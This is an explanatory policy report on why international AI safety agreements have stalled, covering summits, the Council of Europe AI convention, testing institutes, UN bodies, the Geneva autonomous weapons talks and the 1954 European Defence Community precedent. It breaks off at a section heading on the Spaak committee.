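# Options for reviving international AI safety cooperation after a stalled treaty

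## What has been agreed on AI safety, and what has stalled

Governments cooperate on AI safety to limit the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could cause through misuse, accidents or systems escaping their operators' control. This cooperation became a distinct field of diplomacy in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Since then governments have issued a series of summit declarations, opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature, linked their national testing institutes and created a scientific panel at the United Nations. They have not concluded a treaty that limits the most dangerous AI systems. Some of these efforts are continuing, while others have slowed or stopped. The options for reviving a stopped effort depend largely on the stage it had reached.

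### From negotiation to entry into force

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Once delegates have negotiated and adopted a final text, governments may sign it. Signing declares their support but in most cases does not yet bind them. A state that has signed formally agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications.

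The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows how long a treaty can take to ratify. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. All 46 helped draft it, along with the EU, five observer states (including the United States and Japan), six other countries and 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and international bodies, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*. The Council adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The EU signed on the first day but still needed the consent of the European Parliament, which voted in favour by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*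 (2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing it (Council of Europe, 2026).

Signature has some legal effect in the meantime. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, obliges states not to act in ways that would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty they have signed. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes this as less than full legal commitment but more than a gesture.

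A treaty has stalled when its negotiation, ratification or operation has stopped advancing, whether or not anyone has declared it dead. Negotiations have stalled on autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. Treaties already in force can stall too. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

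Most of what governments have agreed on AI safety takes the form of declarations and statements of intent, which are political commitments rather than treaties. A government that ignores one may lose credibility but breaks no law, and the next government can drop it without any formality. Leaders can adopt a declaration quickly, at the end of a two-day meeting, because no parliament has to vote. Even a binding treaty may contain only loose duties. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls the Council of Europe convention "expressive hard law". It is a treaty, but for now it works mainly as a signal, because governments gain in reputation by signing while the institutions meant to oversee it have yet to start work.

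### Developers, compute and open weights

A safety treaty would have to reach frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Most are private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Advanced model development and large-scale computing remain concentrated in a small number of countries, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. This concentration means that few governments would need to agree, but an agreement without those few would miss most frontier systems.

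Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, usually counted in arithmetic operations. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, priced at $10,000 each, for about 100 days (Stanford, 2026). An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training, so the whole set running at full speed would have performed about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. Chips in a large training run typically reach perhaps a third of their peak, so the true figure was probably nearer 2 × 10²⁵. Compute interests rule-makers because it is hard to hide. The same source cites an estimate that training a model like GPT-4 takes about 50 million kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's electricity for 4,500 American homes.

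A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its output. Once a developer has published the weights, neither it nor its government can recall the copies, so a rule that works by giving orders to the developer has to take effect before release.

### The summits: still meeting, with less about safety

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration. The signatories, including the United States, China and India, agreed to work together on the risks of frontier models (Business Standard, *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*, 2026). No later gathering has combined the same membership with a focus on these risks.

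The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI (systems that can perform many different tasks), which has become a series. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Its advisory panel included nominees of 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. The writers had full discretion over the content, so governments did not negotiate the findings line by line, but no government has had to accept them either.

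The main result of the Seoul summit in May 2024 was a set of voluntary promises by sixteen companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not bring below thresholds they had set themselves.

Agreement broke down in February 2025 at the Paris summit, which France named the AI Action Summit and widened to cover jobs, public-interest AI and energy use. About 60 signatories, including China and India, endorsed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Their reasons differed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while Vice-President JD Vance used his speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

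India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, regained broad support with a declaration that committed its signatories to little. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it. The declaration covers seven themes, from human capital to energy efficiency. On security, the signatories noted that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important and recognised industry-led voluntary measures. They also acknowledged a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, and described it as voluntary and non-binding. Business Standard reports that the summit attracted more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments, which suggests that many participants came for investment.

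The AI summits are continuing, with Switzerland due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027, but they have stalled as a route to limits on frontier AI. The number of endorsers rose from 29 at Bletchley to 88 in New Delhi while the safety commitments became weaker, so attendance and signatures are a poor guide to progress on safety.

### The Council of Europe convention: slow

Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the convention to 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists ten signatures on the opening day, 5 September 2024, and eleven over the following 21 months. Fifteen of the signatories are Council member states, and the others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China has not signed. In late October 2026, still only the EU had ratified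 the convention.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states. According to the Council of Europe's summary of the treaty, the convention will then enter into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. For example, if the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

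Progress on the treaty has been slow, with only one ratification in more than two years, but it has not stopped. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania all signed in 2026, and the EU completed its own procedure the same year. Four of the smaller European signatories could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it, without any action by the United States, where a treaty normally needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting.

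The convention's entry into force would settle little about frontier AI, because nothing in it limits the training or release of a frontier model. Its purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so the Data Phoenix headline that called it an AI safety treaty is misleading. It covers the whole life of a system from design to decommissioning, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains, but it excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security.

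The convention is looser still on private companies. Under Article 3, each party chooses whether to apply the main obligations to private actors or to address the risks they create by other means. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway and the EU will apply the main chapters to private actors, which the EU intends to do through its existing AI Act. Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". A state with large AI companies could ratify the convention, choose the second option and change little at home.

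### Testing institutes: alive, under another name

The United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. These are public bodies whose technical staff test advanced models and develop ways to measure what the models can do. Several other governments followed. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members included Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

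Several bodies then dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its new name accurately describes work that its members were already doing, such as joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare their methods. The new name may also have helped keep the United States in the network, given the position it took in Paris, though this is an inference. The network has no treaty behind it and no power over developers, but it offers a later agreement common methods of measurement and people who have already worked together.

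### The United Nations: alive, and open to every state

The newest efforts are the UN's. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, both confined to non-military AI: a scientific panel, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance at which governments and others discuss policy. The panel assesses evidence but cannot prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed its 40 experts in February 2026 over American objections. They include experts from countries that have no frontier developers. The first members listed in the panel's July report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), are from Ethiopia, Cabo Verde, South Africa and Austria.

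The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. It is open to every UN member state, and most of them have no frontier developers. Their governments probably care a good deal about capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills, data and computing power to use AI. They can do little directly about the dangers of frontier models, while access to AI affects their economies now. The New Delhi declaration also stresses affordable access to AI resources. Anyone planning a safety agreement through the UN would probably have to bargain over access as well.

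Forums for discussing AI are increasing faster than the commitments made in them. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) judged that the UN forum was advancing. They also considered that summer's other meetings, including the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China, whose government has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization.

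### The verdict of the AI100 panel

In November 2026, a panel of outside experts reported, as one of its main conclusions, that AI governance is fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security, with little consensus among states on its direction (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). The panel wrote the third report of AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, which asks a panel to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

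Press accounts put the criticism more sharply. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), a Russian article drawing on the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri, reports the panel's view that international talks on AI safety have brought no progress. According to the article, summits, treaties and declarations have appeared piecemeal, and the closing documents have neither legal force nor any effect as norms. The panel also reportedly criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, and doubted that leading countries would follow any rules that emerged.

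The summit declarations are indeed not legally binding, but "no progress" goes too far for the rest. The Council of Europe convention is on its way to becoming binding and already has some legal effect on its signatories. The shared scientific assessments and the joint testing of models did not exist before 2023. The remark about the United States and China carries more weight, because no other group of states could make up for their absence. The two have at least begun to talk. Their presidents discussed AI at the White House on 24 September 2026, according to Fudan University's *China-U.S. AI Dialogue Takes Another Step Forward* (2026).

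### There is no frontier safety treaty to revive

A comprehensive treaty on frontier AI safety would commit the states that host frontier developers to limiting how those companies train and release their most capable models, and would give the parties some way to check on one another. Governments have not signed such a treaty or opened formal negotiations on one. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for treaties on AI safety, but in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) sees little hope at present that Washington and Beijing will accept a binding treaty on the pace of development. Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, instead proposes an international standards body modelled on the boards that oversee global finance.

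Talk of reviving a stalled AI treaty can refer to quite different situations. The Strasbourg convention has a finished text and needs ratifications. Negotiators on autonomous weapons have long disagreed and have no binding text. At the summits, safety has become less prominent, and there is no legal instrument to revive. In all three cases, diplomats can look up who objected and to what.

Governments might someday negotiate a frontier safety treaty and then fail to bring it into force. This hypothetical case may have the most at stake, because only such a treaty would deal directly with the most capable systems. With no record to examine, any plan to revive the treaty has to rest on how governments behave in the narrower AI talks and on what happened when treaties in other fields broke down.

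## Finding out why an agreement stalled

A remedy for one cause of a stall can be useless against another. If one small state blocks a text that everyone else wants, the others can move the talks to a forum that decides by vote. But if the country with most of the frontier developers does not want the agreement at all, the same move produces a treaty without its most important party.

Diplomatic records usually show who objected and what reasons they gave. Those reasons can mislead, because a government that dislikes a rule may find it easier to complain about the agenda or the wording. One way to test a stated reason is to look at how the government behaves where the supposed obstacle is absent. For example, a government that objects only to legally binding rules should be willing to sign voluntary ones.

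### Six causes and their signs

The hardest stall to resolve is one in which a leading power expects to gain nothing from an agreement. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, argues that the United States is in this position. It hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them by international agreement. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay written after the Paris summit, Anton Leicht likewise argues that the United States might want other countries' help with manufacturing, export controls or military bases, but needs nothing from them on AI regulation. A delegation with nothing to gain tends to propose slower timetables and weaker legal forms. Other countries can offer it something it wants in another field,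 or prepare for a time when rivalry does it more harm. Leicht's example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible once Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race and the United States had little need for more ships.

Some governments accept a rule but refuse the inspections that would enforce it. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Leicht thinks secrecy deters both powers from accepting checks, since even a model's size or training compute may be worth hiding. He thinks researchers have made checks more technically feasible but not politically acceptable. Nuclear negotiators faced this problem in 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they banned tests only in the atmosphere, in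 space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. Parties can also forgo oversight entirely, as they do in nearly 40% of arms control agreements according to Uppsala University (2026), which considers this a political choice and a fragile one.

A parliament or ruling party can stop a treaty that its own government has signed. The French National Assembly blocked the European Defence Community treaty in 1954, and the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The usual warning sign is that the government keeps postponing the vote. Before signing, negotiators can consult the legislators whose support they will need, or they can choose a form of agreement that requires no vote. AI diplomacy has no prominent case like this, perhaps because so few agreements have reached a parliament.

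Where a forum decides by consensus, one state can block a decision that all the others support. A large, stable majority that never gets a result is the sign of this problem. The talks on autonomous weapons run by consensus because they are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a less visible problem at the UN, where negotiators who need everyone's agreement may settle for the weakest text that all can accept. The obvious remedy is a forum that votes, but the objecting state could still refuse to join the agreement.

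Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and so about how much they would give up for an agreement. As a result, they send officials of very different rank, with very different budgets, to the same talks. Leicht cites the US "diffusion framework" of January 2025, since withdrawn, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. It put India in the second tier and divided the EU's members between tiers. Leicht expected governments that understood the stakes to respond with threats and high-level bargaining, and he took their mild reaction as evidence that diplomats had not noticed what was at stake. That inference is open to doubt, because the framework came out in the last days of the Biden administration and governments had good reason to wait for the next administration. If Leicht is right, shared scientific assessments and briefings for foreign ministries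 would help more than a better draft treaty.

Finally, governments can come to see the subject differently during the talks. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which officials began as a technical law about consumer markets. Once AI had become politically prominent, governments saw the act as economic policy with implications for security, and ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists. They had little reason to trust compromises that officials had reached under different priorities, so they reopened them, and the act almost failed. Wilkinson and colleagues report that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken its requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products are built, because they worried about competitiveness.

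The EU finished its AI Act in 2024, so a deal can survive being reopened. But the EU had advantages that treaty negotiators usually lack, including a fixed legislative procedure and majority voting among its governments. Talks between states would be safer if they were short, involved political leaders early and divided the subject into parts that governments could adopt separately.

| Cause | Visible sign | Case | Remedy it suggests |
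|---|---|---|---|
| A leading power sees no gain | It proposes slower timetables and weaker legal forms | Naval arms race before the 1922 Washington treaty | Offer it something it wants, or prepare for a time when rivalry costs it more |
| Checking would expose secrets | It accepts the rule but refuses inspectors or data | The 1963 test ban, which did not cover underground tests | Limit only what outsiders can observe, or develop checks that reveal little |
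| A parliament or ruling party refuses | The government postpones the vote or loses it | US Senate vote on the nuclear test ban, 1999 | Consult legislators before signing, or use a form that needs no vote |
| One state can block consensus | A large majority never obtains a decision | Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva | Move to a forum that votes |
| Governments disagree about AI's importance | Delegations differ widely in rank and budget | Mild reaction to the US chip tiers, 2025 (disputed) | Build shared evidence and brief foreign ministries |
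| The subject changes meaning | Political leaders reopen points that officials had settled | The EU's AI Act | Keep talks short and the parts separable, and involve leaders early |

### Two pessimistic accounts and the events since

Wilkinson and colleagues sort the barriers to AI governance into four groups, including rivalry between the United States and China and the weakness of international institutions. These institutions lack enforcement powers and technical staff, and have lost American support as the United States has withdrawn from bodies such as the World Health Organization.

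Their third group concerns the imbalance between governments and companies. They cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. The British government gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. Most regulators cannot test frontier models themselves and depend on what developers choose to report. Such a government might sign a treaty in good faith but be unable to tell whether its own companies were complying.

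The last group of causes is a decline in shared facts and values. The paper argues that trust in science, media and government has fallen in many democracies, and that governments which cannot agree on evidence cannot agree on whether a party has broken the rules. This seems the weakest part of the argument for AI, because the shared scientific assessments and joint model tests have continued through the rivalry, although neither has had to settle an accusation of cheating.

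Leicht is particularly doubtful about middle powers, the states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead frontier AI. He argues that they know less about AI than the governments they want to constrain and have little to bargain with. Washington and Beijing may also suspect that any rule these states propose is meant to help them catch up. He attributes the decline of the British summit series to its growth, which brought in participants with other priorities. Both accounts conclude that serious agreement will probably have to wait for a crisis, and recommend preparing for one.

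Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that competition between the US and China had stalled discussion of global AI governance. But in September the US government, which both accounts describe as having little interest in any AI agreement, opened an AI dialogue with China. Leicht's account partly allows for this, since he expected Washington to limit itself to hard bargaining with one country at a time. A dialogue also commits neither side to limits or inspections, so the narrower claim that both powers find enforceable agreements unacceptable still stands.

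Lack of interest does not fully explain the American position. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays reporting by *The Guardian*, says that, by the US account, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control of autonomous weapons around the Asia-Pacific summit in November. That same month, American diplomats in Geneva declined to support a binding treaty on these weapons. The United States appears willing to discuss AI risks directly with China while it resists binding rules in a forum of 128 states. A revival plan could use that willingness but would have to address the resistance separately.

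### How a treaty could fail inside China

A treaty can also stall after ratification if a party does not carry it out at home. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, enforced by national regulators. To comply, China would need a regulator with enough independence from politics to stop training runs, withdraw licences and even dissolve companies.

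Chinese regulators do not have that independence. In 2020 they halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. If leaders can have regulators stop a company for political reasons, they can also have them leave a company alone. A regulator under pressure from a leading developer and its allies in government might at first overlook an under-reported training run and eventually miss a dangerous system.

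Much of the enforcement would fall to local officials, whose careers depend on growth and investment. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. The practice changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. AI developers and data centres bring a region money and prestige, so local officials would have similar reasons to protect them.

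Companies could evade the rules even if officials were diligent. A developer might use grey-market chips to train several models that each stay below a compute threshold, then try to combine them into a more capable system. Internal review boards would offer little protection, because those in Chinese technology companies often lack the independence and political backing to challenge management.

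China's leadership might abandon the treaty. While China depends on foreign chips, it has a reason to comply to keep its access to them, but that reason would weaken as its own chip industry improved. Other countries have abandoned treaties too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while it was developing nuclear weapons.

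China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese facilities under treaty and works with national bodies that sit within Party-led ministries. An AI treaty could likewise require competent regulators and outside access, but not political independence. It could require inspections run from Beijing and offer local regulators training and equipment, which would also give foreign experts an inoffensive reason to be present. These precedents all come from other industries, and they show how an AI treaty might fail or succeed in China but not how likely either is.

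### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

The longest record of stalled AI diplomacy concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss them, and experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Formal expert talks followed.

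At the December 2021 review conference, most members wanted to start negotiating binding rules. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, which got little support. The conference agreed to ten more days of talks in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures.

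In 2023 members gave the expert group the more definite task of formulating, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, drafted a text and revised it as the talks went on. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that view.

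In den Bosch said in March 2026 that consensus was hard to reach even on non-binding elements, ThePrint reported. The group nevertheless adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to the United Nations' transcript of that month's preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the group had agreed on elements that describe the weapons in question, require human judgement and control, set out ways to reduce risk and deal with responsibility for the weapons' use.

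Delegates made concessions to reach this agreement. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike.

In September, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and considerable advantages in the weapons, according to the United Nations transcript. He said each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control, and that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive. Russia thus prefers the one forum where it can block a decision. Britain also wanted to keep the work there, but for the forum's legal and military expertise.

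Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed launching negotiations at the November 2026 review conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. They wanted a treaty within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. In October, the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against, and China abstained. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had opposed a resolution on the same subject in December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), so American opposition had hardened.

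Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's first day, 16 November. It demanded that observers, including the EU and campaign groups, speak only at the end of each session, but no other state supported this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia had raised a similar objection two years earlier, forcing members to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Russian delegation deliberately prolonged the talks, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept.

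Members reached the compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), and gave themselves until 2028 to produce an instrument. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thoni, said in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. The expert group may recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), which leaves the main dispute open. Members have still moved since 2021, when they agreed to elaborate only "possible measures".

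There is clear evidence that the consensus rule was one cause of the stall. A majority wanted negotiations in both 2021 and 2026 but did not get them, and Russia halted the opening day without any allies.

Experience with autonomous weapons also supports the explanation that leading powers see no gain in an agreement. US governments of both parties have answered calls for a treaty with slower, voluntary alternatives. President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. A 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, was a rough test of how much the forum matters, because its declaration had no legal force and no state could veto it. The United States and China, the two largest military powers, still declined to sign, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did so,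 BTW Media reports.

We cannot tell from the record how much each of these two causes contributes. The veto lets reluctant states stop the talks with few consequences for themselves, and nobody knows which of them would hold out if the others could proceed without them. Even the list of reluctant states is uncertain. RBC-Ukraine lists France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the opponents of binding law. But IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating it. China reportedly expressed support for a new protocol in November, a month after abstaining in New York.

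The record also cannot show whether a government lacked interest in an agreement or feared that others would cheat. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Each government might accept limits if its enemies kept them too, but worries that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit its restraint. In negotiations, a government with this worry behaves much like one that simply wants the weapons. Reliable checks might persuade the worried government, but would not persuade the one that wants the weapons.

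A change in how governments see the weapons probably worsened the stall but didn't cause it. Semi-autonomous drones now play a large part in several wars, and European governments have begun to leave the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. But the four main opponents had already blocked negotiations in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Disagreement about the weapons' importance is a weak explanation, since states on both sides consider them important. Parliaments have had no part in the stall, because there has been no treaty to ratify.

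States may have more common ground than the public argument suggests. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* warns that treating a ban as the only success can hide where states already agree, or how complicated their differences are. The elements states adopted in September are some evidence of common ground, but states reached consensus partly by deleting what divided them.

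The work up to 2028 should provide some of the missing evidence. If the United States accepts a voluntary text with real requirements for human control, it probably objected mainly to legal obligation, and a non-binding agreement could be a useful first step. If it rejects that text too, a weaker legal form or a different forum is unlikely to persuade it to join.

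## How Europe restarted integration after its defence treaty failed

In August 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty that would have given six West European states a common army. Less than three years later the same six governments signed the treaty that founded the European Economic Community, which later became the European Union. This recovery is usually cited as a precedent for a sectoral approach, in which governments start cooperating in one limited field and hope to expand into others. It only partly supports that approach, because for decades the new cooperation did not extend to defence, the field in which the treaty had failed.

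### Coal, steel and the High Authority

The six states had already pooled control of one sector, coal and steel. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German production under a common authority. Jean Monnet, the French planning official behind the idea, wanted to stop German industrial power from threatening France again. *Jean Monnet's Grand Design for Europe and its Criticism*, by Su, reports that in 1943 he had suggested a harsher method to Charles de Gaulle, which was to break up Germany and separate off its industrial regions. A shared authority had the advantage that West Germany could accept it.

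France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951. Its executive, the High Authority, had nine members who were barred from taking instructions from their governments. The Community was supranational, meaning that its executive could bind companies and states without every government's agreement. The High Authority could tax coal and steel production, demand information from companies, send officials to check it and fine companies that evaded their obligations. In a severe glut or shortage it could help impose production quotas or allocate supplies, but it generally needed the consent of the six governments' ministers to do so.

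Trade grew quickly. *Orchestrating Europe* reports that the Community ended discriminatory transport pricing, which cut cross-border rates by about 30%. Imports of steel products into France and the Saar, a German border region then tied to the French economy, rose from 27,700 tons in 1952 to 117,600 in 1953.

### The defence treaty and its rejection

After war broke out in Korea in 1950, Western governments feared a Soviet attack in Europe, where they had 14 divisions against the Eastern bloc's 180, writes the historian Harold James. The United States wanted West Germany to rearm, but many French politicians dreaded a new German army. In October 1950 the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed creating a European army and having German soldiers serve only in it.

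The six governments signed the treaty creating the European Defence Community on 27 May 1952. It provided for a common budget, common uniforms and an executive of nine commissioners. West Germany would supply 12 of the 43 divisions, and these 12 would answer to the Community instead of the government in Bonn, according to Wikipedia's *Treaty establishing the European Defence Community*. NATO's supreme commander would direct the whole force in operations.

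All six signatories had to ratify the treaty. West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg did so, but the French National Assembly rejected it on 30 August 1954, by 319 votes to 264. Italy, which had been waiting for France, withdrew its own bill in June 1955, as Geopolitical Monitor recounts.

Gaullists objected to the loss of sovereignty and Communists to an alliance with the United States. Other deputies feared German rearmament in any form or disliked Britain's absence. The case for the treaty had also weakened by the time of the vote, 27 months after the signature, because Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended. The prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, tried to win over opponents with protocols that would have loosened the treaty, but he did not stake his government's survival on the vote. De Kerckhove calls that choice staggering in *Why So Much Hesitation Over a Common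 European Defence?* Nobody ever formally terminated the treaty, and some Europeans now propose ratifying it late.

### A plainer substitute

Governments agreed on a replacement within eight weeks. They decided at conferences in London and Paris that West Germany would join NATO and the Western European Union, an enlarged version of a 1948 defence pact among Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The new union limited German weapons, but each state kept its own army and no common executive could overrule a member government.

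In December 1954 the French Assembly approved this arrangement, although it gave West Germany the national army that Pleven had tried to prevent. American and British pressure helped change the result, but the two votes still suggest that some deputies objected more to a supranational command than to German soldiers.

*The Failure of the European Defense Community and Europe's Path to Dependence* (Uribe Henao, 2025) describes the substitute for the defence treaty as hasty and notes that its members preferred to rely on NATO. But it settled the most urgent question. Loth's *60 Years ago* reports that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, persuaded his partners to wait until the Paris agreements were in force before holding a new conference on integration. The six governments could then discuss trade and energy without reopening the argument about armies. They could turn to these less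 sensitive subjects partly because NATO, led by the United States, had taken over defence.

### Messina: two routes at once

The first proposals for a relaunch dealt with particular sectors of the economy. Officials at the High Authority wanted to extend integration to other fuels and transport, because coal competed with other fuels and freight costs affected coal and steel prices. Monnet, by then the High Authority's president, put his hopes in a community for civil nuclear energy. It was expected to give France cheap power and keep West German nuclear work under supervision. None of the six countries yet had an established nuclear industry that might resist.

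The Dutch foreign minister, Johan Willem Beyen, argued in a memorandum of April 1955 that the sectoral method favoured the chosen industries at the expense of consumers and the rest of the economy, and would probably lead to cartels. He wanted a customs union, an area with no internal tariffs and a common external tariff, as a step towards full economic union. The French government feared for its weaker industries and would endorse only the atomic plan. West German officials found the common market easier to accept. Monnet and his colleague Pierre Uri therefore combined the proposals to give governments that wanted one a reason to tolerate the other.

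The six foreign ministers met at Messina, in Sicily, from 1 to 3 June 1955. According to Loth, officials had to announce on the second evening that there was no agreement, and the ministers then reached one in a hurried session that ended at four in the morning. They committed to very little. CVCE's *Resolution adopted by the Foreign Ministers of the ECSC Member States* (1955) states that the next step should "first of all be taken in the economic field". It lists transport, energy, nuclear power and a common market for study by a committee of government delegates and experts.

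Two procedural decisions proved important. The French minister, Antoine Pinay, ensured that the committee would examine technical feasibility and not draft treaties, which made it easier for France to take part. The Benelux ministers asked for a politician as chairman. Deschamps explains in *The Messina Conference* that their colleagues agreed readily because they had shown little interest in procedure. The governments chose Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister.

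### The Spaak committee and Britain's departure

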